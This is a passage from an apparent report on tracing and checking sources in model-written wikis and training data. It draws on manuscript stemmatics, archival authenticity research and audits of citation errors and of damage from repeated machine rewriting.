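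The calculation also depends on the inspector drawing at random from all claims and catching every error. Three hundred claims from ten pages that the model compiled from one bad scan are more like a sample of one. An inspector who overlooks one error in five can only put the rate below about 1.25%, and Cochran's two human judges differed by eight percentage points on the same claims, which suggests that overlooking errors is common. Repeating the inspection until a sample comes out clean makes the result misleading. At a true error rate of 1%, an owner who draws five samples has about a 22% chance that at least one is clean, so the record should include every sample and its result. It should also give the version of the knowledge base, because the result doesn't apply to pages the model rewrote after the inspection.

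A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one category. For example, a wiki might almost always get names right but get one in ten dates from old scans wrong. A sample of 300 items that included only five such dates would probably miss the problem. To put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate for dates from scans, the inspector needs to check about 300 of them.

### Which copies count as evidence

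Even if every cited source supports the claim, the sources may all go back to one document. Editors of ancient texts face this problem constantly because they usually have only copies that scribes made from other copies. Ten manuscripts that agree may all derive from the same earlier copy, in which case they provide no more evidence than one manuscript would.

Editors use a stemma, a family tree of copies. The Modern Language Association defines it as a diagram that shows which text each later text was copied from, including lost texts. They usually draw one to reconstruct an early version that no longer exists.

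Editors work out a manuscript family tree from mistakes. Agreement in correct readings shows little about descent, because scribes who copy accurately will agree whichever manuscripts they used. But if two manuscripts are missing the same line, or have the same nonsense in place of a name, one scribe probably copied the other's manuscript or both copied one that already had the mistake. If manuscript B has every mistake in manuscript A and a few more, B probably descends from A.

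When B derives wholly from A and A survives, the editor discards B as evidence for the original wording, because B adds nothing where it agrees with A and any differences are the scribe's slips or guesses. Such a copy has "no authority", in the MLA glossary's terms. The editor uses B again if A has since lost a page that B preserves, or if the author personally revised B. Age alone doesn't determine whether a copy counts as evidence, because a late copy of a lost manuscript can be independent evidence while an early copy of a surviving one is not.

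The bridge date has a small family tree of its own:

```
Engineer's report, 1931
├── Tourist leaflet
│   └── Local history blog
└── Wiki page
    └── Model trained on the wiki
        └── Page on a second wiki
```

A reader who searches for the date the bridge opened could find 1884 in five pages and documents, and also get it from the model. The others all derive from the report, so an editor would not count them as evidence for the date. The later copies are still useful for tracing how the engineer's "probably" disappeared.

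The top of the tree is also the best place to quote from. In a 1950 essay, the editor Walter Greg observed that printers who reset a book usually kept its words but felt free to modernise its spelling and punctuation. A later printing could therefore be fairly reliable for an author's words but not for these details. A model that summarises changes words as freely as those printers changed punctuation, so a wiki page it writes is a poor guide to the source's wording as well as its spelling and punctuation.

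### Counting independent sources

The effect on confidence is easiest to calculate with odds. In this example, the odds that the bridge opened in 1884 start at 1 to 1, and a source is four times as likely to give 1884 if that date is right as if it is wrong. Each independent source therefore multiplies the odds by 4, while a faithful copy leaves them unchanged because it would repeat 1884 whether or not the date was right.

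| Three sources that give 1884 | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Two independent, one copy | 1 × 4 × 4 × 1 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| One source and two copies of it | 1 × 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A wiki that counts citations would treat all three rows alike.

Often nobody knows whether one source copied another. Suppose there is an even chance that the leaflet's writer took the date from the engineer. If the writer worked independently, the leaflet would give 1884 with a probability of 80% if the date is right and 20% if it is wrong. Allowing for possible copying raises these figures to 90% and 60%. The leaflet then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the report and leaflet together give odds of 6 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 for two independent sources. Even a moderate suspicion of copying therefore removes most of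 a source's value as evidence. If a knowledge base has no record of where a source got a claim, it should treat that source as closer to a copy than to an independent source.

Two language models that give the same answer may have learned it from the same web page, and neither can reliably identify that page. Counting them as two independent sources would be a mistake, even if they came from rival companies.

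The editor's tree of copies, or stemma, is a conclusion that can be wrong, so the inspector of an edition tests it against the recorded differences between copies and reports the result. A "derived from" entry in a knowledge base should get a similar test. If a source listed as independent of the report has the same odd misspelling of the engineer's name, the entry is probably wrong.

A family tree of manuscripts works best when each scribe copied from one manuscript. Some scribes compared two and picked the better reading line by line. Editors call the resulting copy contaminated. Its mistakes come from more than one branch of the tree, and a careful scribe may have removed the errors that would have shown where the text came from. With enough contaminated copies, nobody can work out a single line of descent.

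Pages in an LLM wiki routinely merge material from several sources. The diagram above is too simple because the wiki page took the date from both the report and the leaflet. After a year of revisions, a page may draw on dozens of sources and other pages, and a family tree of whole pages would be useless. A record for each claim is easier to manage because a single date has fewer sources than a page. Software can trace the claim back to every document with no recorded source and count those documents. For the bridge date, the count is one. The count is only an upper limit on the number of independent sources, since these documents may have copied from something that nobody recorded.

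Wiki software can log which documents were in a model's context window when the model wrote a sentence, whereas an editor has to infer which texts a scribe had at hand. But the log can't show what the model drew from its training data, so any machine-written claim may have a source that the log leaves out.

### What makes a record authentic

An archive receives letters, registers and files from an organisation and has to assure people decades later that these are the same documents. *Picking Our Text* (MacNeil, 2005) compares how archivists authenticate records through description with how editors establish texts. Archivists look less at the wording and more at the object's history.

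Editors and archives first developed their methods to detect forgeries. In 1681 the French Benedictine Jean Mabillon published rules for telling genuine medieval charters from false ones, with facsimiles of two hundred originals. *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry* (MacNeil, 2004) describes how this discipline, called diplomatics, grew into a general study of how organisations make documents. In the 1990s and 2000s archivists adapted it to electronic records, which anyone with access can alter without leaving a visible trace.

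The fullest treatment comes from InterPARES, an international research project on the long-term preservation of electronic records. Its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) defines an authentic record as one that "is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption", and divides the proof of authenticity into two parts.

A record's identity distinguishes it from every other record. It includes the names of the people involved, the dates on which they wrote, sent, received and filed the record, the matter it deals with, any attachments, and its links to other records of the same activity. The people named include the author, who has the authority to issue the record; the writer, who puts it into words; and the originator, who owns the account that sent it. A wiki page could need all three names, because a company may be responsible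 for the page, a model may have worded it, and an employee's account may have run the job.

A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in every essential respect, even if its bits have changed. A plain-text copy of an e-mail can be authentic if it keeps the sender, recipients, date and content, while an authentic copy of a map has to keep the map's colours. A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a stricter test because it changes if a single character does. Comparing hashes can show that a file has stayed the same, but not whether a change is important or trivial.

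MacNeil reports that when the project studied electronic systems in use, the organisations seemed more concerned with integrity than with identity. They had passwords, audit trails and backups, but they recorded authors, recipients and related files inconsistently, and many systems didn't capture some of these details at all.

### Presumption and verification

Archivists can infer that a record is authentic from how its creator made and kept it, which is called a presumption of authenticity. If that evidence is weak, they can verify the record by examining it directly. InterPARES lists methods such as comparing the record with a copy or backup kept elsewhere, looking for it in a register of incoming and outgoing mail, analyzing the text, examining the medium forensically, studying audit trails and getting testimony from a trusted third party.

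"Verified" in this sense means that the document is genuine, not that anyone has confirmed its contents. Using the same word for both checks will mislead people, so a knowledge base should record "this is the engineer's report" separately from "the report supports this sentence".

The requirements come in two sets, which count differently:

| | Benchmark requirements | Baseline requirements |
|---|---|---|
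| What they cover | How the creator made and kept the record | How the archive keeps and copies it |
| Number | Eight | Three |
| Examples | Recorded names and dates, limits on who can alter records, protection against loss, a rule on which copy is official | Unbroken custody, documented copying, a description of all changes since creation |
| How they count | Each one met, even in part, strengthens the presumption | The archive must meet all of them before it can attest to a copy |

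The difference makes sense because an archive can't change the past habits of the office that made a record and can only weigh the evidence the office left. But the archive controls its own copying, and one undocumented step there can undermine all the earlier evidence.

A knowledge base could divide its requirements in the same way. Web sources come with whatever information their publishers supplied, so a graded judgment suits them. The owner controls every step from ingestion to the training file and can apply a pass-or-fail test to those steps. The owner would then exclude any claim that lacked a recorded source version or had gone through an unlogged rewrite, however plausible it looked.

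### Custody and kinds of copy

In 1922 the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson based trust in archives on the interests of the office that keeps the records. The office needs accurate files for its work, so it and its successors take care of them, and custody is unbroken. According to *Authenticity and Appraisal*, archivists who were asked to declare a record authentic would say only that it was as authentic as when it reached the archive. In 1949 Herman Kahn advised archivists to refuse firmly if a researcher asked them to declare a document genuine, because that judgment belonged to the researcher.

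That division of labour depended on the researcher being able to examine the original, which no longer exists for electronic records. A computer stores a document as components and reassembles them whenever someone opens it. It has to put the parts in the right order, present them in the right form and restore the document's links to related records, and each step can go wrong. *Authenticity and Appraisal* therefore replaces unbroken custody with an "unbroken chain of preservation", in which someone documents every change and copy from the record's creation onwards.

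The chain also needs a trustworthy keeper. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* requires a trusted custodian to show that it has no reason to alter the records or to let others alter them. Karpathy's pattern meets this requirement for the raw sources, which the model reads but never changes. It doesn't meet it for the wiki pages, because the model that writes them also maintains their log. An owner can easily fix this by storing the page history and check results where that model has no permission to edit them.

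InterPARES distinguishes three kinds of copy:

- A copy in the form of the original is identical to the original but later.
- An imitative copy reproduces both content and form, though a reader can always tell it from the original.
- A simple copy reproduces only the content.

A photographic scan of the engineer's report is an imitative copy, and a complete plain-text transcription is a simple copy. If the report had been a digital file, a duplicate of it would be a copy in the form of the original. Any of these copies is authentic if the official keeper attests to it, and the attestation stands until somebody proves it wrong.

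By archival standards, a wiki summary or a passage that EntiGraph generates from a source is a new document by a different writer. It is not even a simple copy, because a simple copy has to reproduce the content. It therefore needs its own name, date and links to its sources. A knowledge base that files a summary under its source's name misidentifies it as the source.

Archives also keep imperfect copies. If a keeper knows that a copy fails to reproduce the elements that express a record's identity and integrity, the keeper must document this and make the documentation readily available to users. For every copy, the keeper records the date, the person responsible, the relation between the copy and the original, and the effect of copying on form, content and use. A note on the transcription of the engineer's report might read "year on page 12 smudged in scan; handwritten remarks in the margin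 omitted". The note would mark the digit as uncertain for a later model and let someone look for the missing remarks.

In the *Principles and Criteria*, InterPARES accepts that digital signatures identify the sender and show that nobody altered a file in transmission, but finds them insufficient to establish a record's identity and integrity over the long term. It treats authentication as a declaration that an authorised person or body makes at a particular moment. The rest of the documentation has to show what happened to the record before and after that moment.

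### An authentic record can be false

Archivists distinguish a record's authenticity from its reliability. According to *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (MacNeil, 2001), a record is reliable if it can stand for the facts recorded in it, which people judge largely by how close the observer was to the events. A record is authentic if it is what it is claimed to be and nobody has corrupted or falsified it since its creation.

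A record can be authentic or accurate without being both. Suppose the engineer confused the Corvane Bridge with another bridge nearby. The archive's copy of the report could meet every InterPARES requirement and still give the wrong date. A forged 1884 newspaper notice of the opening could happen to give the right one. A perfect archive of the RegenTribes page that misdates Karpathy's text would preserve the mistake exactly, along with evidence of which bot made it and when.

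The terminology can be confusing. The 2002 requirements begin with dictionary definitions, one of which defines "authentic" as worthy of belief "as conforming to or based on fact", but their working definition omits the reference to fact. Anyone who sees an "authentic" label on a web page is likely to assume the dictionary meaning.

Good provenance therefore can't replace checking a claim, but it can help editors judge reliability if it records how the source knew. The engineer wrote 47 years after the event and could not consult the toll book. A reporter who attended the opening would have been a better witness to the date, though perhaps a worse one to the construction. John Locke, whose ideas about evidence MacNeil places at the root of archival thinking, advised weighing the number of witnesses, their integrity and skill, the consistency of their testimony and any contrary testimony.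 Editors would add that the number of witnesses matters only if they are independent.

### Objections to the archival model

The most probing criticism of InterPARES comes from MacNeil, who chaired the task force that wrote its authenticity requirements. MacNeil published doubts about the approach during that work and afterwards.

MacNeil's 2001 article is a philosophical argument that standards of authenticity are human constructs, which grew out of seventeenth-century ideas about evidence and the needs of bureaucracies. A signature, for example, is supposed to guarantee that a record is true, but it can also stop people from asking what the official who signed it intended or left out. A "human-verified" badge on a wiki page could similarly stop readers from asking what the person checked, which is a good reason to store the check itself as well as its result. MacNeil and Mak (2007), in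 *Constructions of Authenticity*, also describe authenticity as contingent and changeable.

MacNeil answers this objection in the same article. Society wants officials to account for their actions, which requires standards for records, even if those standards are provisional and need revising from time to time. A claim can be true enough to act on under stated conditions without being certain.

The 2004 article raises a more practical problem with the template of an ideal electronic record that InterPARES built and tested against real systems. MacNeil reports that after the second round of case studies, large parts of what the researchers had found did not fit the template. They kept the template and changed the criteria for choosing cases. The interview script also came from the template, so the interviews could confirm or contradict its categories but were unlikely to turn up new ones.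 The method worked well on fixed documents with clear boundaries, but when a system held fluid data, the researchers could only list what seemed to be missing or wrong.

This weakens the requirements as a description of how electronic records behave, but the model may still be useful as a tool. MacNeil compares it to the sociologist Max Weber's ideal types, which are deliberate simplifications that should be judged by their usefulness rather than their truth. On this view, the researchers' mistake was to turn a diagnostic tool into a rule about what records ought to be. InterPARES could also respond that its principles apply only to records with fixed form and stable content, not to digital objects in general. But that would exclude many of the systems that organisations rely on, because their form or content keeps changing.

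A wiki that a model revises every day is very fluid, so MacNeil's criticism applies to it directly. The problem is smaller when the wiki becomes training data, because the developer trains on a copy from a particular moment. That copy has fixed content and clear boundaries, so archival requirements fit it much better than they fit the live pages.

### Records of what an AI system did

The current phase of the project, InterPARES Trust AI, runs from 2021 to 2026. It began with the question of what AI would look like if archival concepts and methods informed its development (*Trusted Data Forever*, 2022). By May 2025, it had 101 partner organisations in 42 countries, according to *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025). Luciana Duranti, who directs the project, calls its answer to undocumented machine processing "paradata".

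*Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) uses the project's definition of paradata, which covers the procedures and tools used to create or process information and the people who carried out the procedures. The term comes from survey research. In the late 1990s the sociologist Mick Couper saw that a computerised questionnaire could log keystrokes and scrolling as well as answers, and that researchers could use the log to find where a question was confusing.

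Specialists who build digital models of ruined buildings later adopted the word "paradata" for a purpose closer to epigraphy. Under their guidelines, the London Charter, they should record whether a model shows what the evidence supports or a hypothetical restoration, and how they reasoned from the evidence to the restoration. Mark Mudge, a critic in that field, called the line between paradata and ordinary metadata a "distinction without a difference", but agreed that creators should document their process. His objection seems fair, and a knowledge base can keep these records without calling them paradata.

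Duranti divides the material into technical and organisational records. The technical records include the model and its version, its training data and settings, test results and logs. The organisational records are the policy that allowed the model's use, staff training and assessments of the model's effects. When people and an AI system share decisions, the log should also show when and why control passed from one to the other. The important information is often how entries relate to each other. The record for the bridge page has to connect the finished sentence with the scan and with whoever approved the merge, which separate logs of the scan, the prompt and the sentence would not do.

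Duranti also explains why a model's name cannot fill the "author" field. Under existing law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the author responsible for a record. In the 2002 scheme, the model would be at most the writer, and the author would have to be a person or organisation. Many wikis name only a model, which leaves nobody answerable for the page.

Dynamic systems are still difficult to preserve. One of the project's case studies examined a digital twin at Carleton University in Ottawa, a virtual copy of campus buildings that is updated with sensor data. Many of its records change constantly, and Duranti concludes that nobody can preserve them as they are. Separate contractors and departments each control their own part of the system, and no one governs the whole. A knowledge base that combines several models, web sources and volunteer editors could easily have the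 same problems.

So far this work consists mostly of concepts, case studies and recommendations. It makes a good case that accountability requires such records, but it has not measured whether keeping them reduces errors. The law gives limited guidance on what to keep. In *Navigating accountability*, Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025) read AI laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Singapore. They found that these texts clearly describe activities that imply keeping records, but they had difficulty identifying which specific documents would be enough to show that an organisation had used AI accountably.

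## Audits of quotation, citation and machine rewriting

To measure how often a text misreports its sources, researchers draw a sample of its claims and compare each one with the source it cites. An audit should count three kinds of failure separately: the source does not exist, it exists but does not support the claim, or it supports the claim but does not contain the quoted words. A claim can pass all three tests and still be false if the source is wrong.

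### How often people misreport their sources

Scholarly papers provide a human baseline for the second failure. Researchers call any claim that misrepresents its cited source a quotation error, even if the claim is a paraphrase. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations in medical writing. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%) and that 8.0% were seriously wrong, which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. In one early example of a serious error, a paper made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error changed "42 abscesses in 40 patients" to 42 patients.

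The error rate depends heavily on what the auditors count. An earlier meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas found a rate of 25.4%, but some of its studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although a paper may cite one reference several times. When they divided by an estimate of the number of quotations instead, the rate for the same 28 studies was 17.0%. An audit of a wiki could likewise count pages, citations or claims, and its result is hard to interpret unless the auditor says which.

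Other fields have similar rates. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations in leading journals and found errors in 25%. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, asked 2,648 authors to each judge a citation of their own work. They considered 16.6% of the citations wrong, with no significant difference between disciplines. Authors know their own papers better than outside checkers do, but some may be oversensitive about them, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Only 11.3% said they had ever taken action over an inaccurate citation, so most of these errors presumably stay in print.

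Many auditors also count secondary quotations as errors. A secondary quotation cites one source, such as a review article, for a finding that the source took from another paper. Baethge and Jergas put the rate at 5.3%, based on 18 studies. An LLM wiki makes secondary quotations by design whenever it cites its own summaries.

The error rate for a single source can be far higher than these averages. Wakeling and colleagues describe a study of papers that cited a commentary arguing against the use of a scale for judging the quality of medical studies. In 98% of the indirect quotations, the papers presented the commentary as supporting the scale's use. The study's researchers concluded that most of the citing authors had not read it.

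### Whether the cited source exists

Invented references are the best-known fault of model-written text and the easiest to test for, since a checker only has to look for the work, but definitions still differ. *CiteAudit* (2026) is a benchmark for reference checkers in which every reference was labelled by hand. It counts a reference as "hallucinated" if no matching work was found or if an essential detail, such as the author list, was demonstrably wrong. A real paper cited with the wrong authors therefore gets the same label as a nonexistent one, although a knowledge base editor can correct the first reference and has to delete the second.

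*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audited the references in survey papers about AI and found that only about 0.1% were fabricated. Because this rate is so low, the revised version drops the first version's projections that citation errors would build up from one generation of surveys to the next. The audit covers only preprints in one subfield, whose authors had a chance to check their references, so the fabrication rate in raw model output could be higher. No second person checked the 326 verdicts, and 280 of them depend on automatic records and general bibliographic knowledge, without an individual search.

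The same audit discusses "chimeric" references, which combine a title, authors and an identifier that don't belong together. Nobody knows yet how often later papers copy them. But the odd combinations would make copying easy to trace, just as editors use shared scribal mistakes to identify related manuscripts.

Web sources are harder to check because pages move, disappear or block some visitors. *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a legal research system, reports a human re-check of 65 claims that a Gemini model had already graded. The model had opened 20 of the cited pages, and the person could open only 5 of those. The person could also open 10 pages that the model had marked as unreachable. The two used different software and slightly different tests, and some pages may have changed between the checks. A record containing only "link works" is therefore of little use. The owner of a knowledge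 base should save a copy of each page at ingestion and check claims against that copy.

A citation can point to a real source that does not support the claim. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) describes a protocol, which its developers tried on 30 academic documents, in which a model marks a citation "VERIFIED" when the title, authors, year and venue match and the model can retrieve relevant content. Whether the source supports the claim is checked separately and later, so a reader who sees only the label could easily think the claim had passed both tests.

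### Whether the source supports the claim

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long, model-written research reports, has a useful way of recording the second test. Under its checking instructions, each claim gets two verdicts. The citation verdict uses only the sources the report cited, and the fact verdict may use any evidence supplied. Either can be "supported", "partial", "contradicted" or "insufficient material", and a failed download doesn't count as a contradiction. For the sentence "The Corvane Bridge opened in autumn 1884", the citation verdict would be "partial", because the engineer wrote "probably" and referred to first traffic. The fact verdict would be "insufficient material" unless somebody found evidence outside the report and its copies.

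Models can do some of this checking well. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of model agents that write and check scientific papers. To test the agents, the developers pointed some citations at the wrong paper and widened some claims beyond their evidence, for example by extending a result from one dataset to two. In three repetitions, the agents caught every planted error. They raised no false alarms about the unaltered citations and two about the unaltered claims, both of which a careful colleague might also have questioned. However, the developers chose the errors, and a citation of the wrong paper is easier to notice than a missing "probably". The test does not measure how often the agents catch mistakes that models make by themselves.

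A checker that is too strict can fail to confirm many true statements. In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, Adam and Kliegr (2024) tested the open model Llama 3 70B on 3,438 biomedical statements, half true and half false, using passages from research abstracts. They counted a statement as confirmed only if the model found direct proof in the passages. The model confirmed only 44% of the true statements, and 88% of the statements it confirmed were true. These figures imply that it also confirmed about 6% of the false statements.

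The usefulness of such a checker depends on how many claims are wrong to begin with. Suppose a wiki has 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true, and the checker performs as it did in the experiment:

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 418 | 532 |
| False claims | 3 | 47 |

Over 99% of the confirmed claims are correct, but only about one in twelve of the 579 unconfirmed claims is false. Deleting all the unconfirmed claims would remove nearly all of the wiki's errors, but also more than half of its true content. Current models would probably confirm more of the true claims, but "not confirmed" should still be a separate status from "contradicted".

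In the same paper, a demonstration on the database Wikidata confirms that Václav Havel received the Concordia Prize, based on a passage from a birth-chart page on an astrology website. The passage does support the claim, but the verdict alone doesn't show where the support came from, so a record should also identify the source.

### Checking claim by claim

Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *ProvenanceTrace*, tested a system that checks every claim in an answer. It splits sentences into the smallest separately verifiable claims, so "revenue of USD 4.2B and net income of USD 0.8B" becomes two. It then searches for evidence, ranks the results and keeps the top five passages. It compares ordinary claims with the evidence by meaning, and checks numerical claims more strictly, by value, unit and scale. Finally, a model rechecks any claim that seems unsupported.

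| | Financial advice | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence searched | The agents' own data and logs | Wikipedia |
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting passage among the top five | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims rated as supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |

Saxena and colleagues call the remaining 12.6% and 30.4% the hallucination rate. But in the Wikipedia test, the search failed to find a supporting passage about 27% of the time, nearly as often as the system rated a claim unsupported. Wikipedia may support many of those claims in passages the search missed. The financial figure has a different weakness, because the system compared the final advice with what the agents had collected and written along the way. If an agent logged a wrong share price and the advice repeated it, the claim would count as supported.

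The test shows that checking tens of thousands of claims one by one is practical, with runs averaging 85 seconds for finance and 161 seconds for general questions. It provides little evidence of accuracy, because the company's own model judged whether the claims were supported, and the paper includes no human check of those judgements and no comparison with other methods.

### Quotation, compression and inference

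These audits don't report how often the words in quotation marks are missing from the source. Software can easily test for this third failure by searching the saved source for the quoted string, after standardizing spaces, line breaks and quotation marks. If it finds no match, either somebody altered the words or the scan has a reading error, and a person can check which. A quotation that matches can still mislead by leaving out a qualifier. The engineer's report contains the exact words "carried its first traffic in the autumn of 1884", but the word just before them is "probably".

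Most sentences in a wiki aren't quotations, so they need other checks. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to label how each sentence uses its sources. After every sentence, the model writes one or more links, each giving a document, a sentence in it and one of three types. The bridge page could use all three:

| Type | Meaning | Example from the engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
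| Quotation | Copies the source's wording, with small changes at most | The bridge probably carried its first traffic in the autumn of 1884. |
| Compression | Condenses one or more source sentences | The bridge probably carried traffic from 1884, but the toll book is lost. |
| Inference | States something the sources imply but don't say | The engineer could not check the date in the toll book. |

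The type determines what a checker has to do. The checker compares a quotation's wording with the source, looks for what a compression left out, and examines both an inference's premises and the step from them to the conclusion. But "quotation" in this scheme allows small rewrites, so a knowledge base that requires exact wording would need a stricter fourth type.

To build their dataset, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o propose the links, and then people screened them and three experts checked both the evidence and the type. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results and compared it with 14 others. A model judge scored each kind of link from 0 to 5:

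| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |

Inference was the worst type for 11 of the 14 other models. Compression was worst for two, and one scored equally badly on both. These results don't prove that the models reasoned badly, because the scoring rules give zero when the reference answer has an inference link and the model's answer has none. A model that drew a sound conclusion but labelled it "compression" would score zero. The scores measure whether models can describe their own use of evidence, which most of them did poorly unless they were copying. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

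The trained model scored 92 out of 100 when it had to find only the right documents, but 51 when the sentence and type also had to match. A score of 100 means that the model found every correct link and added no wrong ones. A wiki whose citations name only a file therefore leaves out the sentence and type, which are harder to identify.

The full training method rewarded the model for correct links and for answers close to the reference. Removing the second reward raised the link score from 51 to 60 but made the answers much worse. A developer who trains a wiki-writing model only to produce good citations may get well-cited pages that don't answer the question.

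### Sources cited and sources that shaped the answer

A model may have ten documents in its context window and cite two. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tries to find out whether the other eight affected the answer. It removes one document at a time, generates the answer again and measures how much the wording and the citations change. If removing a document changes the answer a lot, the document is labeled "used" if it was cited and "uncited influential" if it was not.

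The paper's worked example is a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the right two documents. According to the removal test, only one of the two had much influence on the answer, as did seven uncited documents. The other cited document was labelled a "hallucinated citation", although it was real, relevant and in the model's context.

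The distinction is important, but this example is weak evidence for it. The score compares the words of two answers, so "Yes" and "They were both American" would count as completely different. The ten documents averaged 0.97 out of 1, so the lowest score must have been at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed the wording, perhaps because the small 3-billion-parameter model was sensitive to any change in its prompt. Faizan and Alharthi switched the removal test off for the full run of 7,405 questions because it was too demanding to run, so they have no estimate of how common the gap is.

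Removing one document at a time can also miss influence. If the engineer's report and the leaflet are both in the context window, removing either leaves 1884 in the other, so the test might indicate that neither mattered. A log of the whole context window avoids this problem, although it lists more documents than the model used.

### What repeated rewriting loses

An audit of one answer covers only one step, but a wiki page may go through dozens of revisions, each starting from the previous model's wording. Repeated rewriting can damage a text even if no model is trained on it, so it is a separate problem from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose accuracy or variety.

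Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a passing car. When the other language was Thai, the item had a bus being fined by the tenth round, and the bus getting compensation after an explosion by the fiftieth. The sum stayed near 50,000 throughout, although pounds became dollars, so a check of the numbers alone would have missed most of the errors.

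Facts survived translation much better in French, German and Dutch than in Thai or Chinese, perhaps because the models had seen less Thai and Chinese text. A chain of translations through four languages lost nearly all the facts within ten rounds. In a test on 30 documents, repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts steadily, even with an instruction to keep the full meaning.

A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, preserved more of the original text. So did lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of French translation and then stayed level. This result suggests that a text can settle into a form that the model reproduces faithfully, although Mohamed and colleagues call distortion unavoidable. Their models had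 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the speed of the damage is weak evidence about current systems.

For stronger models and more realistic work, the best evidence is a Microsoft study from April 2026, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville). It tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, subtitles and program code. The study used tasks that can be undone, so it didn't need reference answers. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original ledger. Ten such round trips make 20 edits.

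Software converted each document into its parts and compared them with the original, so that 0.2 kg for 200 g of butter cost nothing while 800 g cost a lot. Average scores out of 100 were:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

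The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, while the average loss across all 19 models was half. Stronger models clearly did better. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, and models newer than any of these are now in use, so today's losses are probably smaller. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but ordinary prose did worse, which is a concern for wikis.

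Laban and colleagues found that a few large failures, round trips that lost at least 10 points, caused about 80% of the total loss. For GPT 5.4, they caused 80.9% of a 28.5-point loss, so catching and undoing them, with nothing else changed, would have reduced the loss to about 5 points. A knowledge base could therefore benefit a lot from a simple check after each edit that blocks any revision with unexpectedly large changes.

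That check would have to cover content as well as length, because the stronger models mostly kept the entries but introduced errors into them. Counting entries reveals deletions, which were mostly a problem with weaker models.

Four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average after 20 edits when they had tools for reading files, writing them and running code than when they had none. Such tools can let a model change one line and leave the rest alone, but the models often wrote out whole files anyway, and the tasks usually required reorganising the entire document. Laban and colleagues used a basic set-up and say that a better one might improve results. They did not test a set-up that blocks a model from changing any sentence except the one it has to correct.

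Their other results support such a rule. Models handled local changes better than splitting, merging or sorting a whole document. GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Its score in the main test rose from 71.5 to 77.8 when the researchers removed related but unnecessary documents from the context window. Short pages, small edits and few extra documents seem to reduce the damage. The models in this experiment had no original to consult, but a wiki keeps its raw sources, so a model can compare each revised claim with its source and repair some of the damage from earlier edits.

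### Contradictions between pages

Checking pages against each other finds a different kind of error. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues) describes a language-model agent that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. In the article on the French title Duke of Châtellerault, for example, a table gives the creation date as 1492, the year the first duke was born, but the text gives 1515. An ordinary fact-checker testing the 1492 date could find the table, see that it agrees and stop before finding the contradiction in the text.

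In the Stanford team's test collection, WikiCollide, 34.7% of the 955 facts contradict something else in Wikipedia (41.0% in the portion reserved for testing). These percentages describe only the collection, because the team selected facts that looked likely to be inconsistent. To estimate the rate for English Wikipedia as a whole, they drew 700 facts at random. The agent flagged 44 and people confirmed 23, which gives 3.3%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. This is a minimum, since the agent may have missed some.

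Contradictions in Wikipedia carry over into datasets built from it. The team found them in 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark, and in the answers to 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA, a question-answering dataset. A model tested on these datasets can therefore be marked wrong for an answer that another Wikipedia page supports.

Finding contradictions automatically is still difficult. Given one consistent and one inconsistent fact, the best system in the study would rank the inconsistent one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was more useful as an assistant, helping eight experienced Wikipedia editors find 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour than they did with their usual tools.

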